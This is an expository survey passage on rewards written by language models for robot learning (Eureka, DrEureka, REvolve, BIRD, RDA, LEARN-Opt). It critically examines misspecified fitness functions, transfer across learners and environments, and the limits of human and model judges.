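One of the two-handed tasks is described as pouring water from a kettle into a bucket, but $F$ counts a success when the kettle's spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket. Starting from the human reward, one round of Eureka raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. The new reward uses only the distances from the hands to the two handles and from the spout to the bucket, with no term for tilting the kettle or for the water. The policy may well pour the water, but the success rate measures only how often the spout gets close enough to the bucket.

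Two of the door tasks look worse. Both descriptions ask the hands to close an open door, but the fitness function listed for one counts a success when a door-handle distance is above 0.5, and the other when it is below 0.5. Unless the two scenes measure that distance differently, or the paper's list contains a misprint, one of these functions rewards the opposite of what its description asks. When a task's description and $F$ conflict, Eureka keeps whatever satisfies $F$.

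Ma and colleagues recognised that $F$ might not match what people want, and explored this in a small experiment with the humanoid. They replaced the reward reflection with comments from a person who watched the policy, and GPT-4 wrote one reward per round instead of 16. The first humanoid moved in a kind of forward squat jump. When the person asked for running, the next version waddled with its torso very low, and the one after that hopped on one foot. The person then asked for upright running and, when GPT-4 dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso, asked GPT-4 to restore it.

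Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students uninvolved in the research two videos in random order, one of the resulting humanoid and one of the humanoid trained with the best reward selected by $F$. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with human feedback, although it ran a little slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

So $F$ and the viewers ranked the two policies in opposite orders. Whether $F$ was misspecified depends on the goal. The task description asked the humanoid to run as fast as possible. If speed is all that matters, $F$ was right and the viewers were judging something else, but if the designers wanted a robot that runs well, $F$ left out part of what they wanted. The second reading seems closer to how people would use such a robot, and Ma and colleagues give a stable gait as an example of something hard to write as a formula.

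The experiment can't show how often this happens. If viewers had no preference, 15 or more of 20 would still agree on one video about 4% of the time, so 20 votes can establish a strong preference between two videos. But all 20 students judged the same pair of policies on one task, and asking more students wouldn't show whether the result holds for another training run or another robot. The comparison may also favor the feedback method, because the person giving feedback was correcting how the gait looked, and the students judged it from video. Nobody tested whether the steadier-looking humanoid was harder to knock over. Later researchers have collected human ratings of generated rewards to find out how general the problem is.

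### The same reward in different words

The figure of 400 candidates per task overstates how many different rewards Eureka tries. When Yang and colleagues re-ran Eureka, they found rewards within a single batch that differed only in wording. For a four-legged robot running forward, two of the 16 first-round candidates rewarded forward speed and applied the same small penalty for large actions. The main term was named "forward_velocity_reward" in one and "velocity_reward" in the other, and both candidates scored 2.012. In a second pair, for turning an object, both scored 0.059.

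The matching scores probably come from runs that used the same random seed, since independent training runs would rarely agree to three decimal places. If so, a duplicate adds nothing to the search, not even the extra chance at a lucky score that an independent run would give.

Yang and colleagues filter out such duplicates before training by comparing the rewards' text and meaning and keeping one from each near-identical group. Their full method reached scores similar to Eureka's with about half as many training runs, though some of that reduction comes from a separate optimizer that tunes the numbers in each reward. They give only the two pairs as examples and don't report what share of Eureka's candidates are duplicates. That share could be different with GPT-4.

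Even a high share of duplicates would waste a lot of computing but only modestly reduce how much selection inflates the winner's score. If scores are independent and normally distributed, the best of 400 averages 2.97 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 200 averages 2.75, and the best of 50 averages 2.25.

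## Do generated rewards still work with another learner, environment or robot?

Eureka's final tests used the same learner and simulator as its reward search. Someone may later want to use one of its rewards with a newer algorithm, a different scene or a physical robot. A reward can fail for different reasons under each of these changes, so working after one doesn't guarantee that it will work after another.

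### Why the best reward depends on the learner

The best reward depends partly on the learner, and a reward that guides one learner well may be useless or harmful to another. Singh and colleagues therefore write the best reward as $r^*_A$, where $A$ is the agent.

Suppose a robot stands in a long corridor, five steps from its charging dock. Docking earns 10 points and ends the episode. Before each step, the robot compares all plans of up to $d$ steps and takes the first step of the plan that earns the most points. If plans tie, it picks the one that docks soonest, or a random one if none of them docks.

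A robot with $d = 2$ can't see the dock from its starting point, so it wanders until it comes within two steps. The designer therefore adds a bonus of one point for each step towards the dock. Two steps in that direction now earn 2 points and every other plan earns less, so the robot walks straight there.

The bonus stops a robot with $d = 10$ from ever docking, although that robot never needed the bonus. From one step away, docking at once earns $1 + 10 = 11$ points. Taking four steps back and then five forward earns $5 + 10 = 15$, so the robot steps back. It then plans ten steps ahead again, and whenever it is next to the dock, another delay looks better. This happens even with $d = 3$, since one step back and two forward earn 12.

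| Reward | Robot that looks 2 steps ahead | Robot that looks 10 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Docking only | wanders, then docks | docks in 5 steps |
| Docking, +1 per step towards the dock | docks in 5 steps | never docks |
| Docking, +1 per step towards and −1 per step away | docks in 5 steps | docks in 5 steps |

The last reward removes the problem because every route to the dock collects the same total bonus, so the robot gains nothing by delaying. But a search that scored rewards with the short-sighted robot would give the last two rewards the same score, so the scores wouldn't show which one also works for a better planner.

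Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, measured how the value of a bonus changes with how far ahead an agent plans. They reused the worm-hunting bird, but let it see the worm and varied its planning depth from 0 to 9 steps. For each depth they searched for the best mix of a reward for eating and a bonus for actions the bird hadn't taken recently. At depth 0 the bird moved at random whatever the reward. At intermediate depths the bonus helped a lot, in some cases as much as planning two steps further. From depth 8 the bird could plan a route to the worm from anywhere, and no reward did better than one for food alone.

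Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a learner without limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's goal. If so, part of a tuned reward's advantage should disappear as learners improve, even when the reward isn't misleading. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) study how added rewards guide imperfect learning algorithms, and point out that these rewards can also make performance worse.

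A reward may work better in a new environment if the learner stays the same. In two further experiments, Sorg and colleagues gave the bird a model that predicted poorly in one part of each map. On one map, the bird couldn't tell apart two squares in a dark room. On the other, a fan blew it away from the worm, and its model couldn't represent wind that depended on the worm's position. When rewarded only for food, the bird kept re-entering the dark room or pushing against the wind. On both maps, the best rewards penalized the bird for visiting places where its predictions were poor, so it walked around them.

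These rewards transferred well. On the windy map, the bird ate 80.6 worms per 1,000 steps with the reward tuned on that map, 78.2 with the reward tuned on the dark-room map, and 33.5 when rewarded only for food. On the dark-room map, the two tuned rewards did equally well. But both maps exposed the same kind of weakness in the same learner, and each reward had only three adjustable weights, so there was little room to fit the details of one map. Sorg and colleagues call the result preliminary.

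### What happens when people tune rewards by hand

Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), tested whether people fit rewards to particular learners. This is the same paper whose survey Eureka cites on trial and error. It calls a reward $r_1$ overfitted to a learner $D_1$ if some other reward $r_2$ does worse with that learner but better across a wider range $D$ of algorithms, settings and environments:

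$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid r_1, D_1] > \mathbb{E}[M \mid r_2, D_1], \qquad \mathbb{E}[M \mid r_1, D] < \mathbb{E}[M \mid r_2, D].$$

The task metric $M$ is the same on both sides, so a reward can be overfitted in this sense even if the metric is perfect.

Their task was a version of the hungry-and-thirsty world from the 2009 experiments, with food in one corner of a small grid and water in another. Each episode lasted 200 steps, and $M$ again counted the steps on which the agent wasn't hungry. Each reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

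Booth and colleagues first tested 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates how good each action is in each situation. They trained ten agents per reward, added up $M$ over all of training, and ranked the rewards. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. When they lowered the discount factor, which controls how much later rewards count, from 0.99 to 0.8, the rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.07. If we ignore ties, the rankings agreed on the order of about 53.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Changing the learning rate instead gave a correlation of 0.11.

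Noise in the scores probably explains some of this disagreement, because averages of ten runs would not rank thousands of similar rewards the same way twice. It doesn't explain the extreme cases, because the differences remained when Booth and colleagues trained 1,000 more times with the rewards whose results differed most between settings. Summing $M$ over all of training also counts slow learning as failure, so some low-ranked rewards may have eventually produced good policies.

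Changing the learning algorithm also changed which rewards worked best. Booth and colleagues took 107 rewards written by people and tested them with Q-learning and three algorithms that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN). The rank correlation between the rewards' results was 0.25 for PPO and A2C, which work in similar ways, and between −0.08 and 0.13 for the other five pairs. With one reward, DDQN agents were fed for an average of 232,055 of their million training steps, but A2C agents for only 107 steps.

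Those 107 rewards came from a study of 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could win a $10 bonus if the resulting agent was among the ten best. They each tried about four different rewards. Almost all added hints, such as points for not being thirsty, although every available algorithm could learn the task from $M$ alone.

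To check for overfitting, Booth and colleagues tested all the rewards each participant had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C in place of the participant's own algorithm. They counted the final choice as overfitted if one of the person's other rewards beat it by more than 20,000 fed steps out of a million with at least one of the three algorithms. By this rule, 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted. The count excludes eight others who had tried only one reward or submitted one that failed even in easy layouts. One participant had tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN but submitted one that scored 1,031.

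The 68% measures how often people passed over a reward that would have worked much better with another learner. It doesn't measure how much performance their final rewards lost when the algorithm changed, because the test left out the algorithm and settings each participant had chosen. The rule is also fairly easy to meet, because it allows several alternative rewards and three algorithms. Still, a gap as large as the one in the last example is hard to attribute to chance.

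Some rewards failed when only the environment changed. When Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward directly, 25 of the 30 rewards produced the right behaviour with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 14 did with food and water in opposite corners. One reward gave 0.5 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty. Its best policy was to go and eat if food was nearby, but to stay at the water and go hungry if food was far away. A designer who tested this reward only on layouts with food nearby would have missed the problem.

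### Do language models fit rewards to the learner too?

A participant in that study tried about four rewards, while Eureka trains up to 400 candidates per task with one algorithm and one group of settings. A larger search has more chances to find a reward that suits those settings in particular. But a language model draws on reward terms that people have used with many algorithms, and a term such as the distance from a hand to a handle may transfer better than four numbers chosen for a grid world. The human results give reason to suspect that generated rewards overfit to the learner, but they don't show how common this is.

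Researchers can test whether a reward works with another learner by using it to train new policies with a different algorithm and checking whether it still beats the alternatives. The main experiments with Eureka and its two close relatives, REvolve and DrEureka, don't include this test. REvolve uses one learner for driving and another for simulated bodies, but it runs a separate search for each task and evaluates the resulting reward with the learner used in that search. This is evidence that the search method works with more than one learner, but it doesn't show whether any single reward does.

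Transfer between physics engines is also untested, since Eureka's humanoid result in MuJoCo came from a new search. These papers report no failures for either kind of change because neither was tested.

### New roads in the same simulator

Rewards for driving may suit only one scene. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on training driving policies and judged that 13 used rewards for habits as well as outcomes, such as staying near the centre of the lane and not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes may do no harm on a quiet road, but it discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

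*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to write driving rewards for AirSim, a detailed driving simulator, and lets people choose among them. The search trains 16 policies per generation for seven generations. Volunteers watch pairs of 30- to 40-second clips and pick the better driving or declare a tie. The Elo system used to rate chess players turns these choices into a selection score for each reward. The volunteers also tick boxes for what they liked and disliked, and GPT-4 receives this feedback when it revises a reward or combines two.

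Eureka searches greedily, whereas REvolve keeps 13 separate groups of rewards and adds a new reward to a group if it scores at least the group's average. Judges who had taken no part in the search later compared the best policies. They rated REvolve's driving at 1575, against 1499 for a version of Eureka that also used human feedback, 1397 for an expert-written reward and 1586 for a human driver.

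For the transfer test, Hazra and colleagues used the best rewards to train new policies from scratch in two AirSim environments that the search hadn't used. The first had lanes and a completely different landscape, but similar traffic. The second had more traffic, with several cars manoeuvring. The table shows a hand-written driving score and the average number of steps the car drove before the episode ended.

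| Reward or driver | New landscape: score | Steps out of 1,500 | Heavy traffic: score | Steps out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reward | 0.71 | 710 | 0.48 | 71 |
| Eureka | 0.73 | 759 | 0.57 | 99 |
| REvolve | 0.86 | 1,146 | 0.68 | 135 |
| Human driver | 0.95 | 1,500 | 0.75 | 1,000 |

REvolve's reward stayed ahead in both places, which is evidence that it didn't work only on the roads where the search had selected it. Its lead in heavy traffic is less certain, because the error ranges for the number of steps overlap (135 ± 31 against 99 ± 28), and Hazra and colleagues say that the resources needed for training limited their results to two random seeds. They had also tuned the expert reward, setting its weights by an exhaustive grid search.

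In heavy traffic, all three rewards trained poor drivers. The driving score only partly reflects this: REvolve scored 0.68, which is 91% of the human score, but its car lasted only 13.5% as long. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the policy's vision system may be at fault, because it has limited ability to track movement over time and sometimes misses oncoming cars. This would explain why all three rewards did badly, but confirming it would require retraining with better vision. The reward might also need to change for a policy with better vision, because the search selected it for a driver that couldn't reliably see oncoming traffic.

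### From simulation to real robots

A real robot is a harder test because its physics differs from the simulator's in many ways at once. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) first tried a reward from plain Eureka on the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. The task was to run along a five-metre track at 2 metres per second, but the policy trained with that reward failed to walk.

The fitness function for this task measures only how close the robot's speed is to the target. In simulation, a policy can often raise this score by straining the motors or moving unnaturally, so the search tends to favour rewards that don't discourage this. The failure may have occurred because the fitness function left out smooth movement, which a real robot needs, or because the simulator let a rough gait succeed where real physics would not. A test on the robot can't separate these two causes.

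DrEureka changes the procedure in three steps. First, its prompt to GPT-4 specifies that the policy will run on a real robot and includes instructions for a steady torso, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits. The winning reward multiplies five terms, for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. Each lies between 0 and 1, so a policy can't make up for a joint at its limit by running faster. The search still picks rewards by the trained policy's speed alone, so the instructions affect only which rewards GPT-4 proposes.

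Second, a program tests the trained policy in simulation, changing one physical property at a time, and records the range of values at which the policy still succeeds. Third, GPT-4 chooses a narrower range within each of these. In one example, it reduced the range for friction from 0–10 to 0.5–5. New policies then train with physics drawn at random from these narrower ranges, a technique called domain randomization, and run on the robot without further training.

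| Reward | Physics during training | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Eureka | fixed | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka | fixed | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | human-designed ranges | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| Human-written | human-designed ranges | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's ranges, average of 16 sets | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's ranges, chosen without tested limits | 0.09 | 0.31 |

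With fixed physics, the reward written under safety instructions took the robot from a standstill to 1.21 metres per second. But all the DrEureka rows use the same reward, so they don't show how reliably safety instructions produce a reward that works.

The generated reward accounts for little of DrEureka's lead over the human set-up. With the human-designed physics ranges, the robot ran at 1.35 metres per second using the generated reward and 1.32 using the human one, a difference well within the variation between runs. Most of the gain in speed came with GPT-4's physics ranges. The human set-up also trained the robot for a broader task, following a range of speeds, but the test used only one.

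The last row shows how much a reward's success depends on the rest of the training. Without the tested limits, GPT-4 chose physics ranges that made 15 of 16 policies move jerkily and dangerously, and Ma and colleagues recorded their speeds as zero. With the same reward, average speeds ranged from 0.09 to 1.66 metres per second, depending on how the simulator varied its physics.

DrEureka also trained a robot hand to rotate a cube without seeing it. In the paper's headline result, the best policy turned the cube nearly three times as far in 20 seconds as the human-designed one. But Ma and colleagues used the real-world results to pick the best of 16 sets of physics ranges, so selection raised this figure. The average rotation across all 16 was 4.67 radians, 44% more than the human-designed policy's 3.24. These policies held the cube for an average of 16.3 seconds, while the human-designed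 policy never dropped it.

Finally, the four-legged robot learned to balance on a yoga ball. The simulator treated the ball as solid and rigid, but the real one was hollow and soft, and Ma and colleagues warned GPT-4 about this in the prompt. In the laboratory, with a loose tether, the robot stayed on the ball for 15.4 seconds on average, compared with 10.7 seconds in simulation, where random changes to the physics made the task harder. The experiment shows that a generated reward can train a policy that copes with physics missing from its simulator. It doesn't show that a person would have done worse, because there was no human-designed set-up for comparison.

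## Do high-scoring rewards produce the behaviour people wanted?

A reward can score well with a new learner or on a new road and still train behaviour that nobody wanted, because a program usually computes the score in those tests too. People have to watch the robot to find out. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares several search methods under equal conditions and then has people rate the resulting policies.

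### Comparing the methods on equal terms

BIRD, the paper's benchmark, runs every method in one shared program. Methods that choose the best candidate in the same way share the code for it, so a programming detail such as how ties are broken can't be mistaken for a difference between methods. Researchers can also change one setting, rerun the search and measure the effect.

BIRD compares six published methods (Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R*, CARD and RDA) on 21 tasks. Ten tasks come from Meta-World, where a robot arm opens drawers and pushes objects, and five from Gym MuJoCo, a set of simple simulated bodies. Four come from Assistax, where a robot arm helps a patient, for example by scratching an itch. The last two are walking and crawling in HumanoidBench. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and each search trained 40 policies. CARD was the exception, because it ran only on the 15 Meta-World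 and MuJoCo tasks and trained four policies per search.

REvolve did best on every set except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. No other method consistently beat another by more than the uncertainty in the scores.

The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices by adding each one to Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- testing the version of the policy that earned the most from the candidate reward during training, instead of the final version;
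- giving the language model a summary of the feedback;
- using task success as the fitness function;
- keeping the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt.

If none of the 30 choices worked, an average of about 0.75 would still look clearly helpful by chance at the 95% level. Four looked clearly helpful, which is well above that, though one of them could be luck. The gain from using task success also comes partly from the final test on the Meta-World tasks, which measures task success too.

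The other 26 include ideas that earlier papers presented as improvements, such as evolving separate groups of rewards and revising the list of subtasks along with the reward. Some may have real effects too small to detect on nine tasks. But developers usually test an idea on their own system and tasks, and these results suggest that many of the gains they find don't carry over to other systems and tasks.

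Later rounds of a search also seem to change rewards less than one might expect. The researchers measured the distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward, ignoring differences that don't affect the best policy. The generated rewards started out fairly close, at about 0.2 on Meta-World for three of the four methods measured, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. Closeness to the reference reward also had almost no relation to the benchmark score, so comparing a reward's code with the human version is a poor way to judge how well it will train a policy.

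### What the raters saw

Ma and colleagues asked 20 students about a single pair of humanoids. The BIRD study covers 257 clips of trained policies but has only two raters, both co-authors. They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the study's purpose. They rated *completion* (how fully the robot did the task) and, for most clips, *naturalness* (how closely its way of doing the task matched what they expected).

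The table compares completion ratings with benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A rank correlation of 1 means that the clips are in the same order on both measures, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

| Tasks | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
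| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

The low correlations on Assistax and HumanoidBench probably have different causes. On Assistax, the raters were more generous than the benchmark. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched the right spot, so the raters had worse information than the simulator. On HumanoidBench, the raters were much harsher than the benchmark. The score is more likely to be the problem there, because the reference reward gives credit for moving forward with the right posture even when the result doesn't look like walking or crawling.

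The raters agreed more about completion (correlation 0.83 on 24 shared clips) than about naturalness (0.54 on 17 shared clips). They were confident in 60% of their naturalness ratings on Meta-World and 47% on Assistax, but in all 73 of those on HumanoidBench. So "natural" is a fairly clear standard for a walking humanoid but a vague one for a robot arm, because people have no strong expectations of how an arm should move.

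Of the 67 learned HumanoidBench policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed wildly as they moved. A policy could therefore reach a high score without moving naturally. But the low-scoring policies looked unnatural too, since 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench were the lowest possible, so these results don't show that selecting for high scores made the movement worse.

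The problem was less common across the whole study, where 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings (15%) had low naturalness ratings. These percentages are rough because two authors can't represent people in general and HumanoidBench contributed only two tasks.

### A flaw that more testing can't reveal

A trained policy may have a strange gait because the reward is bad, the learner got stuck in a poor habit, or the search picked a lucky run. To test the scorer on its own, BIRD used two hand-written policies. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the high-scoring learned policies.

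The scripts involved no training or search, so bad learning and lucky selection can't explain their scores. The scorer itself rewards the wrong behaviour. For walking, the reference reward multiplies terms for upright posture, forward speed up to 1 metre per second, and low control effort. A backwards hop can satisfy all three, while a robot that walked normally but slowly could score lower. The scorer is therefore misspecified if the goal is to walk roughly as a person does.

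Running thousands more episodes with new random seeds would only make the high score for the robot's hop look more trustworthy. To check whether the behaviour is what people wanted, a researcher has to watch the robot or measure something the reward leaves out, such as which way it faces.

In a more dangerous example, from the scratching task, a policy trained with a generated reward scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force. That is about the weight of a 300-kilogram load and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but it is summed over 1,000 steps, so high scores on the other steps could outweigh a brief spike in force.

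This case supports a weaker conclusion than the scripts do, because it is only one learned policy and doesn't show that the reference reward would give painful scratching a higher score in general. But the policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to represent human preferences. A second reward that measures something different could therefore expose a problem that repeated tests with the first would miss.

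### Letting a model watch the robot

If formulas leave out what people care about, a model that can see the robot's behaviour might judge it better. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fitness function with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. In this system, called RDA, GPT-5 splits an instruction into subtasks, such as walking to a package, placing both hands on it and pushing it. After each training run, GPT-5 reviews 20 frames from each of three episodes, scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and describes any faults. The search keeps the reward with the highest average score, and GPT-5 revises the code to fix the faults.

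In the package task, an early policy moved the package to its destination by leaning on it with the humanoid's torso. The benchmark counted this as full success. GPT-5 scored the hand-contact subtask at only 0.5, then changed the reward so that pushing earned points only when both hands were in place. The humanoid trained with Eureka's reward threw the package.

Lee and colleagues reported two results for each method. *Success* is the benchmark's own yes-or-no check, and *alignment* is how closely the behaviour followed the instruction.

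| Rewards | Tabletop tasks: alignment | Tabletop tasks: success | Humanoid tasks: alignment | Humanoid tasks: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above RDA |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

RDA's main advantage is in alignment on the four humanoid tasks, as rated by GPT-4.1. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 to reduce the bias that could arise if GPT-5, which selected the rewards, also graded the results. But OpenAI developed both models and both judged from images, so they may make similar errors, and the paper reports no human ratings that would show how large those errors are.

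The success check is more independent, because a program computes it from the simulator's state. In a test on two tasks, adding visual analysis to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. The rise in success is good evidence that GPT-5's comments helped train policies that worked, not just policies that another model rated highly.

GPT-5, the judge, sees the candidate reward's code and component values alongside the frames. The values can help, as in the package example, where a low contact value supported what the images suggested. But they come from the code being evaluated, and a component's name or description doesn't always match what it computes, as with Eureka's mislabelled speed penalty. A badly written component with a reassuring name could therefore mislead the judge. RDA also revises the subtask list during the search, so scores from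 different rounds may measure slightly different things.

### What frames don't show

Twenty frames from a 1,000-step episode are 50 steps apart, so a spike in force that lasts five steps has about a 10% chance of appearing in one. Even then, the image shows only that the tool is touching the arm, and a gentle touch can look the same as a painful one. Speed is also hard to judge because it depends on the distance covered between frames, which is harder to estimate when the gait is awkward.

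RDA's results in the BIRD comparison fit this account. It was the only one of the six methods that selected without a benchmark score, and it performed less consistently on Assistax and HumanoidBench. The researchers suggest giving a judge the measurements it needs, such as velocity when a task is about speed. People also noticed that the judge had scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, so the researchers rendered those clips again.

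Human ratings of completion differed from the benchmark scores by about 0.23 on average, whether the policy was poor, middling or good. Claude Opus 5's ratings were about as close to the benchmark as people's on poor policies and slightly closer on middling ones, but on good policies they differed from it by about 0.42 on average. Flaws in the benchmark could explain some of that difference, but the human raters didn't show the same increase. A search that relies on such a judge may therefore fail to identify further improvements once its policies become good.

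Other studies have found similar limits. *OSCAR* (2026), which presents a model that generates robot videos, tested GPT-5 on 100 real robot clips, half of them successes. GPT-5 was given 32 frames from each clip, and its answer matched the human label for 78 clips. It recognised 90% of the failures but missed about a third of the successes.

Suppose a judge with these error rates scores a policy whose true success rate is $p$. It will report about

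$$0.66p + 0.10(1-p) = 0.10 + 0.56p.$$

A policy that succeeds 90% of the time will appear to succeed 60% of the time, and one that succeeds 50% of the time will appear to succeed 38%. The gap shrinks, but the better policy still scores higher, so errors like these would mostly make the search slower. But when the error rates differ between policies, a policy whose failures look like successes gets a higher score than it deserves, and an outer loop will tend to select it.

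*RoboJudge* (2026) gives examples of such errors in computer-generated robot videos. One judge model credited a robot with completing its task although the refrigerator door stayed closed, and GPT-5.5 overlooked extra hands. The best judge's ratings of physical realism correlated at 0.65 with human ratings. *RoboWorM* (2026) also found that vision-language models struggled with fine details of movement and physics. Simulators don't produce extra hands, so these studies are better evidence of how well the models notice visual details than of how often they would misjudge a simulated robot.

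### Letting a model write the metric

A language model can also write a program that measures how well a policy performs the task. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, which works from a written description of the robot and its task. After the first batch of policies has run, a language model reasons about what good behaviour would look like, proposes a metric, and writes code that computes it and ranks the candidates. The system does this three times, then picks the best reward in every round by a vote among the three resulting programs. The programs read exact positions and speeds, so they avoid the problems with frames, but they can measure only what the language model included in its metrics.

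Cardenoso and Caarls ran ten searches with LEARN-Opt and ten with Eureka on each of five tasks, using a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. They then trained with the winning rewards on four random seeds that the searches hadn't used, and checked the results with metrics they had written themselves. Higher scores in the table are better.

| Task and metric | Original reward | Eureka: average / best of ten | LEARN-Opt: average / best of ten |
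|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 / 7.82 | 5.30 / 8.07 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 / 5.90 | 4.46 / 5.42 |
| Cabinet, share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.15 / 0.52 |

On average, both methods found worse rewards than the original on all five tasks. LEARN-Opt's best reward beat the original on four, but its advantage on the cabinet task was uncertain because results varied widely between seeds. Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best of the ten using the human metrics that LEARN-Opt is supposed to replace. They also used the same four seeds to pick the winner and to score it, so the optimizer's curse applies to the reported score.

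To isolate the effect of the generated metrics, they also ran LEARN-Opt with the human metrics. The average for the ant rose from 5.30 to 7.01, while the averages for the humanoid and the cabinet barely changed. This comparison somewhat favours the human metrics, since the final test used them too. In a separate check on 150 sets of candidates, they counted how often the vote picked the same winner as the human metric. Agreement was higher with three programs than with one, and fell when each program used more metrics. They used this result to choose LEARN-Opt's settings. The human metrics therefore had some influence on the system before its final test, as the check covered three of the five test tasks.

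LEARN-Opt, which used the same random seed for every training run in a search, also shows signs of overfitting to that seed. The ant averaged 6.27 with that seed but 5.30 with new seeds, and the cabinet score fell from 0.36 to 0.15. Cardenoso and Caarls suggest that the search had fitted its rewards to the seed. A reward that does well by luck on a fixed seed keeps that advantage from round to round until the seed changes.

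Even perfect agreement with the human metrics wouldn't show that the robots behave well. The humanoid's metric is forward speed, which is close to the fitness function that viewers disagreed with in Eureka's study.

### Evidence that gains can carry over

The BIRD researchers also found improvements that held up on new tasks. Starting from RDA, they tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks and stopped when one beat RDA by 0.21 in average success. This configuration, ERA-U, adds five design choices to RDA. For example, it uses the policy checkpoint rule described above and shows the judge numerical states as well as images. A second configuration, ERA-S, differs from ERA-U only in ranking candidates by the reference reward instead of the judge's rating.

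The 0.21 is probably somewhat inflated, because it is the best of 24 results and most of the other configurations had less training. The full set of 21 tasks is a better test, and there ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second. They kept those places when the researchers excluded the four tuning tasks, and again when they excluded all seven tasks they list as used in development. This is good evidence that the recipes weren't merely fitted to four tasks. The list of seven may be incomplete, though, because the test of 30 design choices used four other tasks, which stayed in the ranking.

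ERA-U's result also suggests that a search guided by a model's judgements can find rewards that do well under a different scorer. Its searches never saw the benchmark score, yet it ranked above every method that used that score except ERA-S. The researchers did use benchmark scores to choose the recipe, but scores on most of the 21 tasks had no influence on that choice, and the rewards the judge preferred still did well on those tasks.

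Part of the lead may come from extra training. RDA and both ERA recipes start each new policy from the best one so far, while the other methods start from scratch, so a policy in the fifth round could have had up to five times as much training. The extra training may not explain much of the lead, because starting from the best policy wasn't among the four choices that clearly helped. But a winning reward might work less well for someone who uses it to train a policy from scratch.

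The ranking also compares search methods, not individual rewards, because each search produced new rewards for its own task. It is based entirely on benchmark scores. On the walking task, the score is forward speed, so a robot that hopped backwards fast enough would count as a success. The two raters who watched the policies found that no method, including ERA-U and ERA-S, consistently combined success with natural behaviour on Assistax or HumanoidBench.

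## Did the losses found with MT-Bench stay best on other tests?

Most of the losses that did well on MT-Bench did not stay ahead on other tests. The top one scored below DPO on a second chat benchmark, where the seven best losses averaged about the same as DPO. DiscoPOP did better on the other tests, but Lu and colleagues singled it out after seeing its results on those tests, which were meant to check it. Its curve also has an odd shape, and training with it failed when one setting was far from the value used in the search.

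### How GPT-4 searched for losses

Lu and colleagues started from a version of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, that had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions (the *base model* below). They trained a copy of it with each candidate loss on the same public set of preference pairs, which took about 30 minutes on eight GPUs. To select among the losses, they used the average grade GPT-4 gave each copy on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up.

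GPT-4 also wrote the candidates. The first prompt included the code and scores of four losses designed by people, and a note that the strength setting $\beta$ was fixed at 0.05. Eureka generates 16 candidates at a time, but this search generated one at a time, and each new prompt included all the earlier candidates and their scores. The search tried about 100 losses.

The paper prints the log of one run. GPT-4 proposed 18 losses, four of which failed the unit tests. The other 14 scored between 6.43 and 7.94, and only one beat DPO's 7.888.

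In the log, GPT-4 also draws conclusions from tiny differences. One candidate scored 7.872, 0.003 above the best so far in that run. Over 160 grades, that difference amounts to half a point on a single answer. GPT-4 inferred that giving more weight to recent examples could help. But the code weights pairs by their position in a batch, which is unrelated to how recent they are. With two pairs per batch on each GPU, the weights were 0.47 and 0.53, so this loss was almost the same as DPO. GPT-4's next proposal built on the supposed success and was the one that beat DPO.

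### MT-Bench and AlpacaEval disagree

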